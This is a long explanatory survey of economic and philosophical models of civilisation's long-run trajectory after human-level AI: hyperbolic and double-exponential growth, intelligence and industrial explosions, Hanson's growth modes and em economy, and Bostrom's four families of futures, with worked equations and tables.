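# Long-run paths of civilisation after human-level AI: runaway growth, superorganisms, stagnation and burnout

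## The question and the shapes growth can take

Economists, philosophers and futures researchers study what could happen to civilisation in the centuries and millennia after human-level AI, meaning machines that can do all, or nearly all, the intellectual work that people do. They ask whether the economy and technology will keep growing, how fast, for how long, and in what kind of society. When such machines will arrive is a separate question.

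*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) defines a long-term trajectory as the path that human civilisation takes over the entire period in which it could continue to exist. Any civilisation descended from the present one counts as human, even if robots or engineered species run it. A trajectory can be drawn as a line on a graph, with time on the horizontal axis. Baum and colleagues deliberately leave the vertical axis unlabelled because present notions of production, or even of population, may not apply to a civilisation not led by *Homo sapiens*. Growth economists mostly use gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. It is a crude measure of a civilisation, but estimates of it go back a very long way.

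Writers on the subject give five main answers.

- Growth runs away: output rises at an ever higher percentage rate until something physical stops it.
- The economy enters one faster era, as it did with farming and again with industry, and later slows.
- Growth stagnates, falling to a low rate or to zero without a collapse, because output comes to depend on what Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call "essential and yet hard to improve".
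- People and machines merge into a superorganism, a society whose members are so specialised and coordinated that it acts as one organism.
- Civilisation burns out because crises come faster than it can innovate, or it turns to a steady state in time to avoid this.

The economics literature describes a similar range of growth paths. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek find that in standard growth models AI could lower the growth rate, raise it once and permanently, make it rise without limit, or make output infinite in finite time.

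The five answers overlap more than they seem to. A superorganism is a form of organisation, and it could go with almost any growth curve. Burnout is a way for growth to end, and the fastest growth may be the most likely to end that way. Runaway growth and stagnation can be early and late stages of the same history. Karnofsky points out in *This Can't Go On* that a growth explosion would quickly approach the limits of what is possible and would then have to slow. So two people who seem to disagree about the shape of growth may be describing different periods of the same curve.

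### Bostrom's four families

*The Future of Humanity*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), sets out an older and widely used scheme that sorts the possibilities into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In a plateau, technology levels off at or somewhat above its present state. A "posthuman condition" has at least one of these features: a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, a large share of people with minds well beyond the current human maximum, near-complete control over what most people's senses take in, the near-disappearance of psychological suffering, or some other change as profound.

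By that definition, human-level AI would probably make civilisation posthuman early on. Bostrom thinks this is almost certain if the AI takes the form of software copies of human brains, because their numbers and lifespans alone would meet the definition. Most of the disagreement among the five answers therefore falls within his fourth family, posthumanity. Bostrom sorts futures by the level of development they reach, while growth theorists sort them by the shape of their growth. A civilisation that grew a millionfold and then stood still for a million years would count as posthumanity for Bostrom and as stagnation for an economist.

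Bostrom's scheme is more useful for judging which futures can last. Recurrent collapse needs a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but too weak to wipe out the species. Each cycle also carries some chance of ending the pattern, through extinction or escape to a higher level. If that chance is 5% per cycle, the probability that the pattern survives 100 cycles is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The pattern eventually ends with probability one unless the chance of ending it shrinks fast enough from one cycle to the next. Bostrom considers a plateau more durable, because a very stable political system with strong surveillance powers could maintain it. Extinction is permanent, so its cumulative probability can only rise. The probability of having reached posthumanity at some point can also only rise, though a posthuman civilisation could later fall back.

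*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) illustrates recurrent collapse with 200 simulated runs of each of a set of thousand-year scenarios. Two scenarios, "Golden Age" and "Out of Eden", never collapsed, while "Sword of Damocles" averaged about 4.5 collapses per run and "Big Brother" nearly ten. These outcomes are more or less built into the scenarios (the two that never collapsed are stories of post-scarcity), so the runs show what such histories would look like but are weak evidence of how likely they are.

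### Three meanings of "singularity"

People use the word "singularity" throughout this debate, but they mean quite different things by it. The usage goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who, as Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958, remarked that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings from the later literature, three of which matter most for the long-run path.

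In mathematics, a growth model has a singularity if its output goes to infinity at a finite date. For example, 1/(10 − t) goes to infinity as t approaches 10. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type II growth explosion. In their Type I explosion, the growth rate also rises without bound, but output stays finite at every date.

The second meaning of "singularity" is a point beyond which we can't predict the future. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that once minds greater than ours drive progress, we reach a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, traces this meaning to black holes, whose event horizons hide whatever lies inside them.

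In 2005, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised a third, looser meaning of "singularity", which requires neither infinite growth nor a point beyond which the future can't be predicted. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes him defining it as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid" that it irreversibly transforms human life.

A singularity in one sense need not be a singularity in the others. Sandberg gives a case in which machine intelligence improves at a constant pace, without accelerating, and passes through the narrow human range. That might produce Vinge's wall, beyond which the future can't be predicted, without any mathematical blow-up. A model with a mathematical singularity, on the other hand, gives a date for it, which is if anything too precise a prediction. Even specialists confuse the meanings. Aghion and colleagues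 read Vinge's 1993 essay as a forecast of infinite output, but Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, described the singularity as "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". Sandberg complains that the confusion lets critics dismiss the subject as unphysical. Only the mathematical sense is exact enough to work with, so the word on its own is best kept for that sense.

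Vinge's sense of "singularity" poses a problem for anyone projecting growth past human-level AI. If nothing beyond that point can be predicted, all five answers are guesses. Bostrom replies that events further in the future are not always harder to predict. It may be impossible to say where a traveller will be one hour into a journey, but fairly safe to say that she will have arrived after five.

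### One equation, several kinds of growth

A single equation covers much of the ground. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, credits it to a 1960 article on human population by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the economy and s is a constant that sets the general pace. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B, so the scale exponent B determines how the growth rate depends on size. If B is zero, the economy grows by the same percentage whatever its size, which is exponential growth. If B is negative, the percentage falls towards zero as the economy gets bigger but never reaches it. If B is positive, the percentage rises as the economy gets bigger, which is superexponential growth.

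For any B other than zero, the solution from a starting size y0 is

y = (y0^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

With B above zero, the bracket shrinks at a steady pace and reaches zero at the date t_c = 1/(s·B·y0^B). Because y is the bracket raised to a negative power, growth is hyperbolic and y becomes infinite at that date.

An economy of size 1 that initially grows at 3% a year has s = 0.03. With B = 0, it doubles about every 23 years forever. With B = 1, each doubling of the economy also doubles its growth rate, from 3% to 6% to 12%. The first doubling takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 4.2, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 33 years. Roodman's preferred estimate from historical data is B = 0.55. Each doubling then takes about 68% as long as the one before (19.2 years, then 13.1, then 9.0), and the blow-up comes after about 61 years.

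Superexponential growth always ends in a singularity within this family of equations, but not in general. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) gives a counterexample in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the economy's size, so that dy/dt = y·log(y). Successive doublings then take times roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These fractions shrink towards zero, but their sum has no upper limit, so the economy stays finite at every date. It grows as a double exponential, which is faster than any exponential. Ord's general test is to add up the time that each small gain takes, all the way to infinite size. There is a singularity only if the total is finite. A formula that seemed to be just a convenient choice can therefore determine whether a model predicts a singularity.

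None of these curves has a ceiling. The standard curve that does is the logistic, or S-curve:

dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/K)

K is the ceiling on y. While y is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. Yearly gains are largest when y reaches half of K, and then they shrink. Sandberg applies the curve to knowledge. If the universe contains only so many useful facts, discovery speeds up until about half of them are known, then slows down. The dramatic part of history would then be a brief transition from primitive to mature technology.

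The table gives the size of the economy for the three values of B and for a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100. All four start at size 1 with 3% growth.

| Years | B = 0 | B = 0.55 | B = 1 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 2.07 | 2.50 | 1.82 |
| 30 | 2.46 | 3.46 | 10.0 | 2.45 |
| 50 | 4.48 | 23.8 | after blow-up | 4.39 |
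| 60 | 6.05 | about 4,300 | after blow-up | 5.86 |
| 200 | 403 | after blow-up | after blow-up | 81 |

After five years the highest and lowest figures differ by little more than 1%. The exponential and the logistic are still within about 3% of each other after sixty years, although the logistic eventually levels off. A few decades of steady growth are compatible with almost any long-run future, so the debate relies heavily on very long records and on theories of what causes growth.

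Hyperbolic growth can also level off into an S-curve. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The claim is that a hyperbola may fit a large part of the growth better than an exponential does, before a limit takes hold. Sandberg compares the infinity in the equation to those in theories of gravity, which mark where the theory stops applying but don't undermine its successes elsewhere. The equation doesn't show what happens near the date t_c. Roodman suggests that output may rise enormously, most likely because of AI, or that the system may implode because economic activity has undermined something it needs, such as natural resources.

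### Why ideas make size matter

The size of an economy affects its growth rate only if its people affect one another. Von Foerster and his co-authors illustrated this with two islands that have no contact, each growing at 3%. Together they also grow at 3%, so size makes no difference and B is zero. If the islanders do interact, they may slow growth by competing for the same land or speed it up by copying each other's inventions.

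Copying is powerful because any number of people can use the same idea at once without using it up. Two farmers cannot use the same plough in two fields at the same time, but they can both use its design. Economists call ideas non-rival for this reason. If a country doubles its workers, land and machines, its output should about double, because it has in effect built a second copy of itself that uses the same ideas. If its stock of ideas grows as well, output more than doubles.

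The other half of the argument is that people produce the ideas. The economist Simon Kuznets observed in 1960 that a larger population contains more "geniuses", whose discoveries benefit everyone. Michael Kremer turned this into a model in 1993. He assumed that technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to population, and that population is always as large as current technology can feed. Together these assumptions make population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is the equation above with B = 1.

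The loop can weaken if ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, so that each new discovery takes more minds than the last. It also weakened when people stopped having more children as output grew. In the United States, by Roodman's figures, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while the country grew far richer. With human-level AI, machines could supply the minds, and the number of minds could grow with output again. An economy can build more machines as its output grows, and it can copy a trained program in far less time than it takes to raise a child. In the tightest version of the loop, which the statistician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion in 1965, the machines also improve their own design.

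## The case for runaway growth

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, sometimes cited as 1966), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would also be better at it than any person. Its successor would be better still, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good therefore called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

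This argument implies that machines keep improving, but not how quickly. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines then improve forever, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion follows only if the gains don't shrink too fast, though Good thought it would "unquestionably" follow. Later writers built models to find out how fast the gains can shrink without preventing an explosion.

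### Faster computers that design faster computers

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff worked out one of the earliest of these models. He started from Moore's law, the long exponential fall in the cost of computing. If machines do the research that keeps Moore's law going, every doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. In Ord's simple version, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

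The version in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is more gradual, because society has to buy the machines. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Society spends money on machine researchers at a rate R, so

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = k·c

The second equation makes the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set k at 0.173, so that the human community alone would halve the cost every four years. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and gives x = 1 + k(c² − 1)/(2R). Putting this back into the first equation gives

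dc/dt = R + k(c² − 1)/2

Once c is large, the community grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, which is hyperbolic growth with B = 1. The blow-up comes after about four and a half years if R = 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. It comes after about 11 years with a tenth of that spending, and after a little over 21 with a hundredth. The hundredfold cut makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the later growth comes from the machines' own research.

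Solomonoff also included hardware costs in his model. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of Moore's law would bring that down to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on gives the 11-year case.

The assumption that k is constant is doubtful. A fixed number of researchers could keep halving the cost of computing every four years forever only if each halving were no harder than the last. Solomonoff knew that Moore's law had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. For those not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He also thought he might have underestimated the machines, because human scientists share ideas slowly, through speech and writing, while the parts of one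 large machine could share all their information.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec examined how much the assumptions behind a singularity can be weakened before it disappears. He wrote W for the world's knowledge and V for computing speed, and first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed by a constant factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, the result is Moore's law. If computers add it at a pace proportional to V, the result is a singularity. Moravec thought this assumption too optimistic, since new inventions often make old ones obsolete, so he tried weaker ones. If speed grows only as the square of knowledge and people keep contributing, dW/dt = W² + 1. The solution, W = tan(t), still goes to infinity at t = π/2. Growth falls back to an exponential only when speed is proportional to knowledge.

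Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, added that in the general growth equation the singularity comes later as B approaches zero. An economy that starts at 3% growth with B = 0.01 would reach it after about 3,300 years. A proof that a model has a singularity is therefore not very informative without a calculation of when it occurs.

Kurzweil prefers a model without a mathematical singularity because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, he makes computing speed proportional to knowledge, as in Moravec's mildest case, which on its own gives exponential growth. He adds that the resources people devote to computing also grow exponentially. The growth rate of knowledge is proportional to those resources, so it rises exponentially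 too, and knowledge grows as a double exponential. He also sees a double exponential in the data. By his figures, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by 2005.

In a double exponential, the growth rate doubles at regular intervals, whereas in hyperbolic growth those intervals keep getting shorter. A double exponential never reaches infinity at a finite date, but it still grows very fast. If an economy starts at 3% growth and its growth rate doubles every 20 years, it will be several hundred billion times larger after a century, compared with about 20 times larger at a constant 3%.

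### Where the returns ratio comes from

Economists add two frictions that Solomonoff left out: researchers get in one another's way, and ideas get harder to find. Recent models of automated research build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. If β is above zero, the same researchers achieve a smaller percentage improvement as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

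growth rate = δ·L^λ·A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls towards zero as A rises. If the number of researchers grows at n% a year, technology's growth rate settles at (λ/β)·n% a year. λ/β is the returns ratio r, the number of times technology doubles in the long run when research effort doubles once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that people therefore try to infer r from history by comparing the growth of algorithm quality with the growth of the research that produced it.

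Now let AI supply all the research labour, and let A measure how efficiently AI software uses its hardware. Twice the efficiency means that the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers. With an amount C of computing hardware,

L = C·A

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the general growth equation with B = λ − β. If C stays fixed and λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises with every improvement and there is a singularity. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each improvement enlarges the workforce by less than the next improvement requires, and progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising.

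*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, software is 512 times better than at the start, and progress that would have taken a year at the original pace takes about five weeks. The remaining doublings, infinitely many, would take less than two more months in total.

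Those values are averages of uncertain estimates that don't rule out an r below 1. λ is also suspiciously high, since a value above 1 means researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. Chan and colleagues warn that computing hardware grew rapidly over the same period, so the estimates may credit software research with gains that came from more hardware.

The AI research workforce could be enormous from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough hardware to generate about 10^13 tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model produces) a day. AI systems have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person a working day. At that rate, the hardware could do the work of some 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The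 estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would need no more computing power than current systems do.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, tested whether the threshold still holds if breakthroughs arrive at random. In their model, a blow-up is still certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise. Randomness affects only the date, which becomes a probability distribution.

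Ord calls growth in the number of equally able AI researchers a "labour explosion", which differs somewhat from what Good had in mind. Ord treats it as a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more productive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is more critical of the model. If researchers differ only in number, then enough first-year computer science students could outdo a star of the field, which he finds implausible. He therefore separates efficiency, the research that AI does per unit of hardware, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

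In Tadepalli's model, AI's efficiency and capability must both improve fast enough for an explosion to occur. If only efficiency improves, progress is limited by how quickly people finish the tasks that AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same hardware is spread over more and more tasks. The share of tasks that only people can do must shrink quickly enough, but it never has to reach zero, so an explosion could begin before AI has fully automated research. Tadepalli's test is stricter than Ord's lower bound, but the two are compatible because Ord's applies once AI can do research as well as people can, and Tadepalli's covers the period before that.

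### An economy whose workers are machines

The argument so far applies to a fixed amount of hardware. But people and machines can build more hardware, along with everything else the economy produces, and this may matter more than clever software.

Labour is what stops an ordinary economy from growing simply by accumulating machines. A second digger adds little if there is only one driver. Once machines can do all the work, including the driving, doubling the machines doubles output:

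Y = A·K

K is the stock of capital, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment, and A is now the output that a unit of capital produces in a year. If the economy invests a share s of its output and a fraction d of its capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate

s·A − d

Suppose that the economy invests 25% of output, that 5% of capital wears out each year, and that capital produces a third of its own value annually. Growth is then an ordinary 3.3% a year. If technology doubles the output of each machine, growth rises to 11.7%. After a second doubling it is 28%, and after a third 62%. A one-off improvement in technology permanently raises the growth rate in this economy, whereas in one that depends on human workers it makes people richer without permanently raising growth. If technology keeps improving by even a small fixed percentage each year, there is a Type I explosion,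 and output eventually grows faster than any exponential.

In the revised version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek find that this result holds across the economic models. Full automation of production would dramatically raise the growth rate by itself. Automated research would speed up the change but might not be enough alone. Economists, including Naudé of RWTH Aachen University, often define "explosive growth" as growth in gross world product of at least 30% a year. At 30%, the world economy would double in about two years and eight months.

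Without faster research, the acceleration in the example would be slow. If A improves by 2% a year, it takes 35 years to double, and growth reaches 28% only after 70 years. Automated production leads to explosive growth within years only if technology also improves much faster, or if robots are very cheap from the start relative to the work they do.

Putting the two loops together changes the picture. Suppose that a fixed share of output pays for automated research, so that L in Jones's equation is proportional to A·K. Solving his equation together with the one for capital shows that capital eventually grows hyperbolically, with

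B = λ/(1 + β − λ)

as long as λ is less than 1 + β. For λ = 0.5 and β = 2, the returns ratio is only 0.25, and a research loop running on fixed hardware would fizzle out. But B is 0.2, which is above zero, so the combined loop has a singularity. As technology improves, capital grows faster than exponentially, and the supply of machine researchers outruns the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The calculation does assume that machines do everything and that nothing else, such as land or minerals, runs short.

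*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the first of these assumptions and lets machines take over only part of the work. In its model, progress in one field of research helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. The simulation takes full automation of software research as given, which is a much stronger assumption than the modest 5% elsewhere.

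### Robots that build robots

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described a physical counterpart to Solomonoff's series, which they call an industrial explosion. They argued that once robots can build robots and the factories that make them, industry could double in size much faster than it does now.

Suppose, for illustration, that a robot and its share of the factories, mines and power stations behind it take two years to produce a copy of themselves, so the stock of robots doubles in two years. If manufacturers learn from experience, and each doubling of the stock cuts the work needed per robot by 20%, the next doubling takes 1.6 years and the one after that 1.28. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into ten years. If manufacturers learn nothing, the stock still doubles every two years, or grows about 41% a year.

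Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* compares the software feedback loop with the physical ones. The research organisation puts the chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating AI progress at about 50%, against about 65% for better chip technology alone and about 80% for producing more chips alone. These figures are judgements based on qualitative reasons, but they suggest a trade-off. The software loop is the fastest, because developers can use improved software almost at once while a chip factory takes years to build, but Forethought thinks it is also the most likely to stop accelerating.

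### Data and capital

Growth could also become explosive without automated scientists. AI systems learn many jobs from records of people doing them, which a working economy constantly generates. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models a loop in which producing goods yields data, the data makes machines better at each task, and firms hand more tasks to machines, whose work yields more data.

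On its own this loop is slow. When the amount of capital is fixed, the share of tasks that people do falls only as a power of time. If it fell as 1/t, it would halve between year 10 and year 20, but not halve again until year 40. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but people do them more cheaply at the going price of computing. Capital alone wouldn't produce an explosion in a standard growth model either, because with a fixed number of workers each extra machine adds less to output than the last.

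In Farboodi and colleagues' model, output goes to infinity in finite time when data and capital accumulate together. They proved that this happens even when tasks depend heavily on one another, returns to data diminish steeply, and capital wears out quickly. More data makes machines better at the tasks they already do and lets them take on new ones, and in the model data never wears out. Every new machine therefore becomes more useful over time, and the work left for people, which would otherwise hold growth back, keeps shrinking. Long-run wages stagnate in the model, so runaway growth would benefit the owners of capital much more than workers.

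The weakest assumption is probably that data never loses value. Records of how an office worked ten years ago may be of little use after machines have reorganised it. But the result doesn't need r to be above 1, so low estimates of the returns to software research wouldn't refute it.

### What the holders of this view expect

Solomonoff took the infinity in his model as a sign that the equations were breaking down. He still thought it very likely that the computer science community, including machines, would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years before the model reached infinity. To show what a scientific community a hundred times larger might mean, he listed the major developments of the previous century, including relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and digital computers, and asked the reader to imagine them all arriving in a single year.

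Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the equations must fail at some point. Some problems must be solved in sequence, however many researchers there are, and hardware can run only so fast. The returns ratio must also eventually drop below 1 as software approaches the best that is physically possible. And economists have tested equations of this kind only on growth rates of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in question. A minimum generation time, the time before one round of improvement can feed the next, would also rule out a literal singularity, as would a limit on energy. Weak links, which are essential tasks that improve slowly, could hold growth back much earlier. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, expects them to slow any acceleration, though he considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate economic growth.

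Ord finds it plausible that AI itself will grow superexponentially while automation shortens each round of improvement. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would settle into an exponential far steeper than today's, then level off as AI approaches some upper limit. How much changes along the way depends on how high that limit is. Even if automation sped up AI research tenfold and then no further, AI would make a decade's progress every year.

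## The case for one faster era that then slows

Ord's sequence, in which growth speeds up, steadies at a much faster rate and finally levels off, comes from models of automated research. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar sequence much earlier, based on economic history. He thinks the economy grows at a roughly constant percentage rate for a very long time, then switches quite suddenly to a much higher constant rate, as it has at least twice, with farming and with industry. He expects machines that can replace human workers to cause the next switch. The era after it would be extremely fast and short, and growth would eventually slow to almost nothing.

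### Two million years in three modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson used 54 estimates of world output from two million BC to the present. For most of that time these are effectively population estimates, because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. The series begins with about ten thousand people, a figure based on genetic evidence.

He first modelled this history as a sum of exponential curves. Each curve starts out tiny and takes over once it outgrows the older ones. The sum needed four curves to fit well, and one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no recognisable era. It seemed to be there only to smooth the slow transition to industry. Hanson therefore preferred a formula that allows a transition to be sharp or gradual:

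output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old growth mode and y that of the new one. When a = 1, the formula is just x + y, and a higher a makes the switch between modes sharper. The best fit has a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. For the arrival of industry, a is only 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial techniques improved farming.

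With this formula, three modes are enough, and the average error is 1.7%. The table also includes the growth of the largest animal brains, which Hanson added as a possible earlier mode.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Growth within the mode | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | about 16 doublings | unknown |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 doublings (about 480-fold) | about 150 times |
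| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 doublings (about 190-fold) | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | over 9.2 doublings (over 580-fold) | about 145 times |

The growth column for the three economic modes compares output with what the earlier modes alone would have produced. The late date for industry marks when the new mode's contribution overtakes the old one's. The economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and 6.3 years is the doubling time it is supposedly approaching.

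Hanson's simplest explanation for why faster growth didn't happen sooner is that a new growth mode needs an economy above some minimum size, density or level of technology. The new mode can then grow unnoticed inside the old economy for a long time. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. The final takeover can be abrupt. A sector that makes up a thousandth of the economy and doubles every two weeks would grow as large as the rest of the economy in about five months.

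### How much two transitions can support

Hanson extrapolated by treating the next speed-up as another draw from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by the three speed-ups in the table gives a next doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. In his illustration, a mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

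The date is much less certain than the speed. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, it should have ended in 1996 or 1976. If it lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did, it will end in 2072.

The close agreement on speed is also weaker evidence than it appears. One of the three speed-ups is measured by comparing the growth of human numbers with the growth of animal brains, so only two are transitions between economies. The four-curve model fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%, but its estimates of the next era's doubling time range from about three weeks to four years.

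Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-curve model predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred three-mode model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition to industry too late. Fitted to the full data, the three-mode model has since overestimated growth. Near the middle of a gradual transition, its growth rate is roughly the average of the old and new modes' rates, which implies that world output should have doubled in about 13 years in the early twenty-first century. By Roodman's figures, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

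Hanson's later writing uses a doubling time of 15 years for industry. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he gives the two speed-ups as 250-fold and 60-fold and expects the economy to double in a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His range of a week to a month fits the older doubling time of about six years.

The evidence for distinct modes is stronger than the evidence for a pattern in them. The best hyperbolic curve missed Hanson's data by 10% on average, and Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, found that nineteenth-century growth was faster than his smoothly accelerating model predicted, as we would expect if industry was a new mode. But in *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky sees no very strong reason for modes to follow a regular pattern in timing or speed, though he considers Hanson's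 extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do. Hanson wrote in the December 2000 version of the paper that the record "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time of days. Two transitions show that such jumps can happen and roughly how large they have been, but to expect another one we also need a plausible cause.

### An economy of copied minds

Hanson argues that most inventions can't be that cause because each improves only a small part of the economy. Even a technology that made manufacturing equipment nearly free would directly affect less than 10% of US output. Human labour is different, since about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages.

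In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) works out what would happen if the first machines to replace people were brain emulations, or "ems". An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to respond much as that person would. Once a good em exists, anyone with the software and suitable hardware can copy it, including its skills and memories.

Cheap copying drives down wages. Suppose that the hardware for one em costs $1 an hour to rent and that its work earns $10. Each extra copy then yields a profit of $9 an hour, so firms keep making copies until competition brings the wage close to $1. Hanson estimates that once about a thousand people's emulations compete for jobs, almost all wages will fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Total output soars in the meantime because there are so many more workers. Their number grows even faster than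 the economy does, so output per worker falls. (Copies of one person might also cooperate so closely that they act almost as a unit, which matters for the idea of a superorganism.)

People can't compete for most jobs once renting an em costs less than feeding a person. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson expects them to retire and live comfortably on their investments, whose value grows about as fast as the economy. People without investments could live this way only if others shared theirs.

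Hanson expects growth to speed up mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make other equipment, as in the economy of machine workers described earlier. Ems could also think much faster than people, but he doesn't think this would raise growth much. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he estimates that factories can usually double capital in a few weeks to a few months. He is less impressed by Good's intelligence explosion, which he considers one of thousands of imaginable feedback loops. Very few loops have ever transformed growth, so he wants strong additional reasons to expect that this one will.

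But the speed of his own loop is hard to justify. An economy that doubles every month grows at a continuous rate of about 830% a year. If it reinvests half its output, each unit of capital must produce about 17 times its own value annually, compared with a third of its value in the earlier example of an ordinary economy. A factory may be able to produce its own weight in goods within weeks, but the economy also needs mines, power stations and buildings, and the slowest of these to build could limit overall growth. If the whole chain took two years to copy itself, growth would still be very fast, but about 24 times slower than Hanson's figure.

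Hanson's growth forecast needs only machines that do most mental work as well as people and that factories can produce quickly, so it could hold without brain emulations. He expected emulations to arrive while other kinds of AI were still less than halfway to human abilities, but AI has since advanced through trained programs instead of copied brains. A review by Econlib (2016) argued that he overstates the difference between emulations and other AI. It said employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life, so his many analogies between emulations and ordinary humans would fail. If so, much of the book's social detail is wrong.

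### Why the fast era would be short

If the next era brings about ten doublings, as earlier ones did, and each takes a month, it will last about ten months. Hanson estimates a year or two. The era would feel much longer to the ems, because he expects most of them to run at about a thousand times human speed. A one-month doubling would feel to them like some 83 years, so their economy would seem to grow more slowly than ours does to us.

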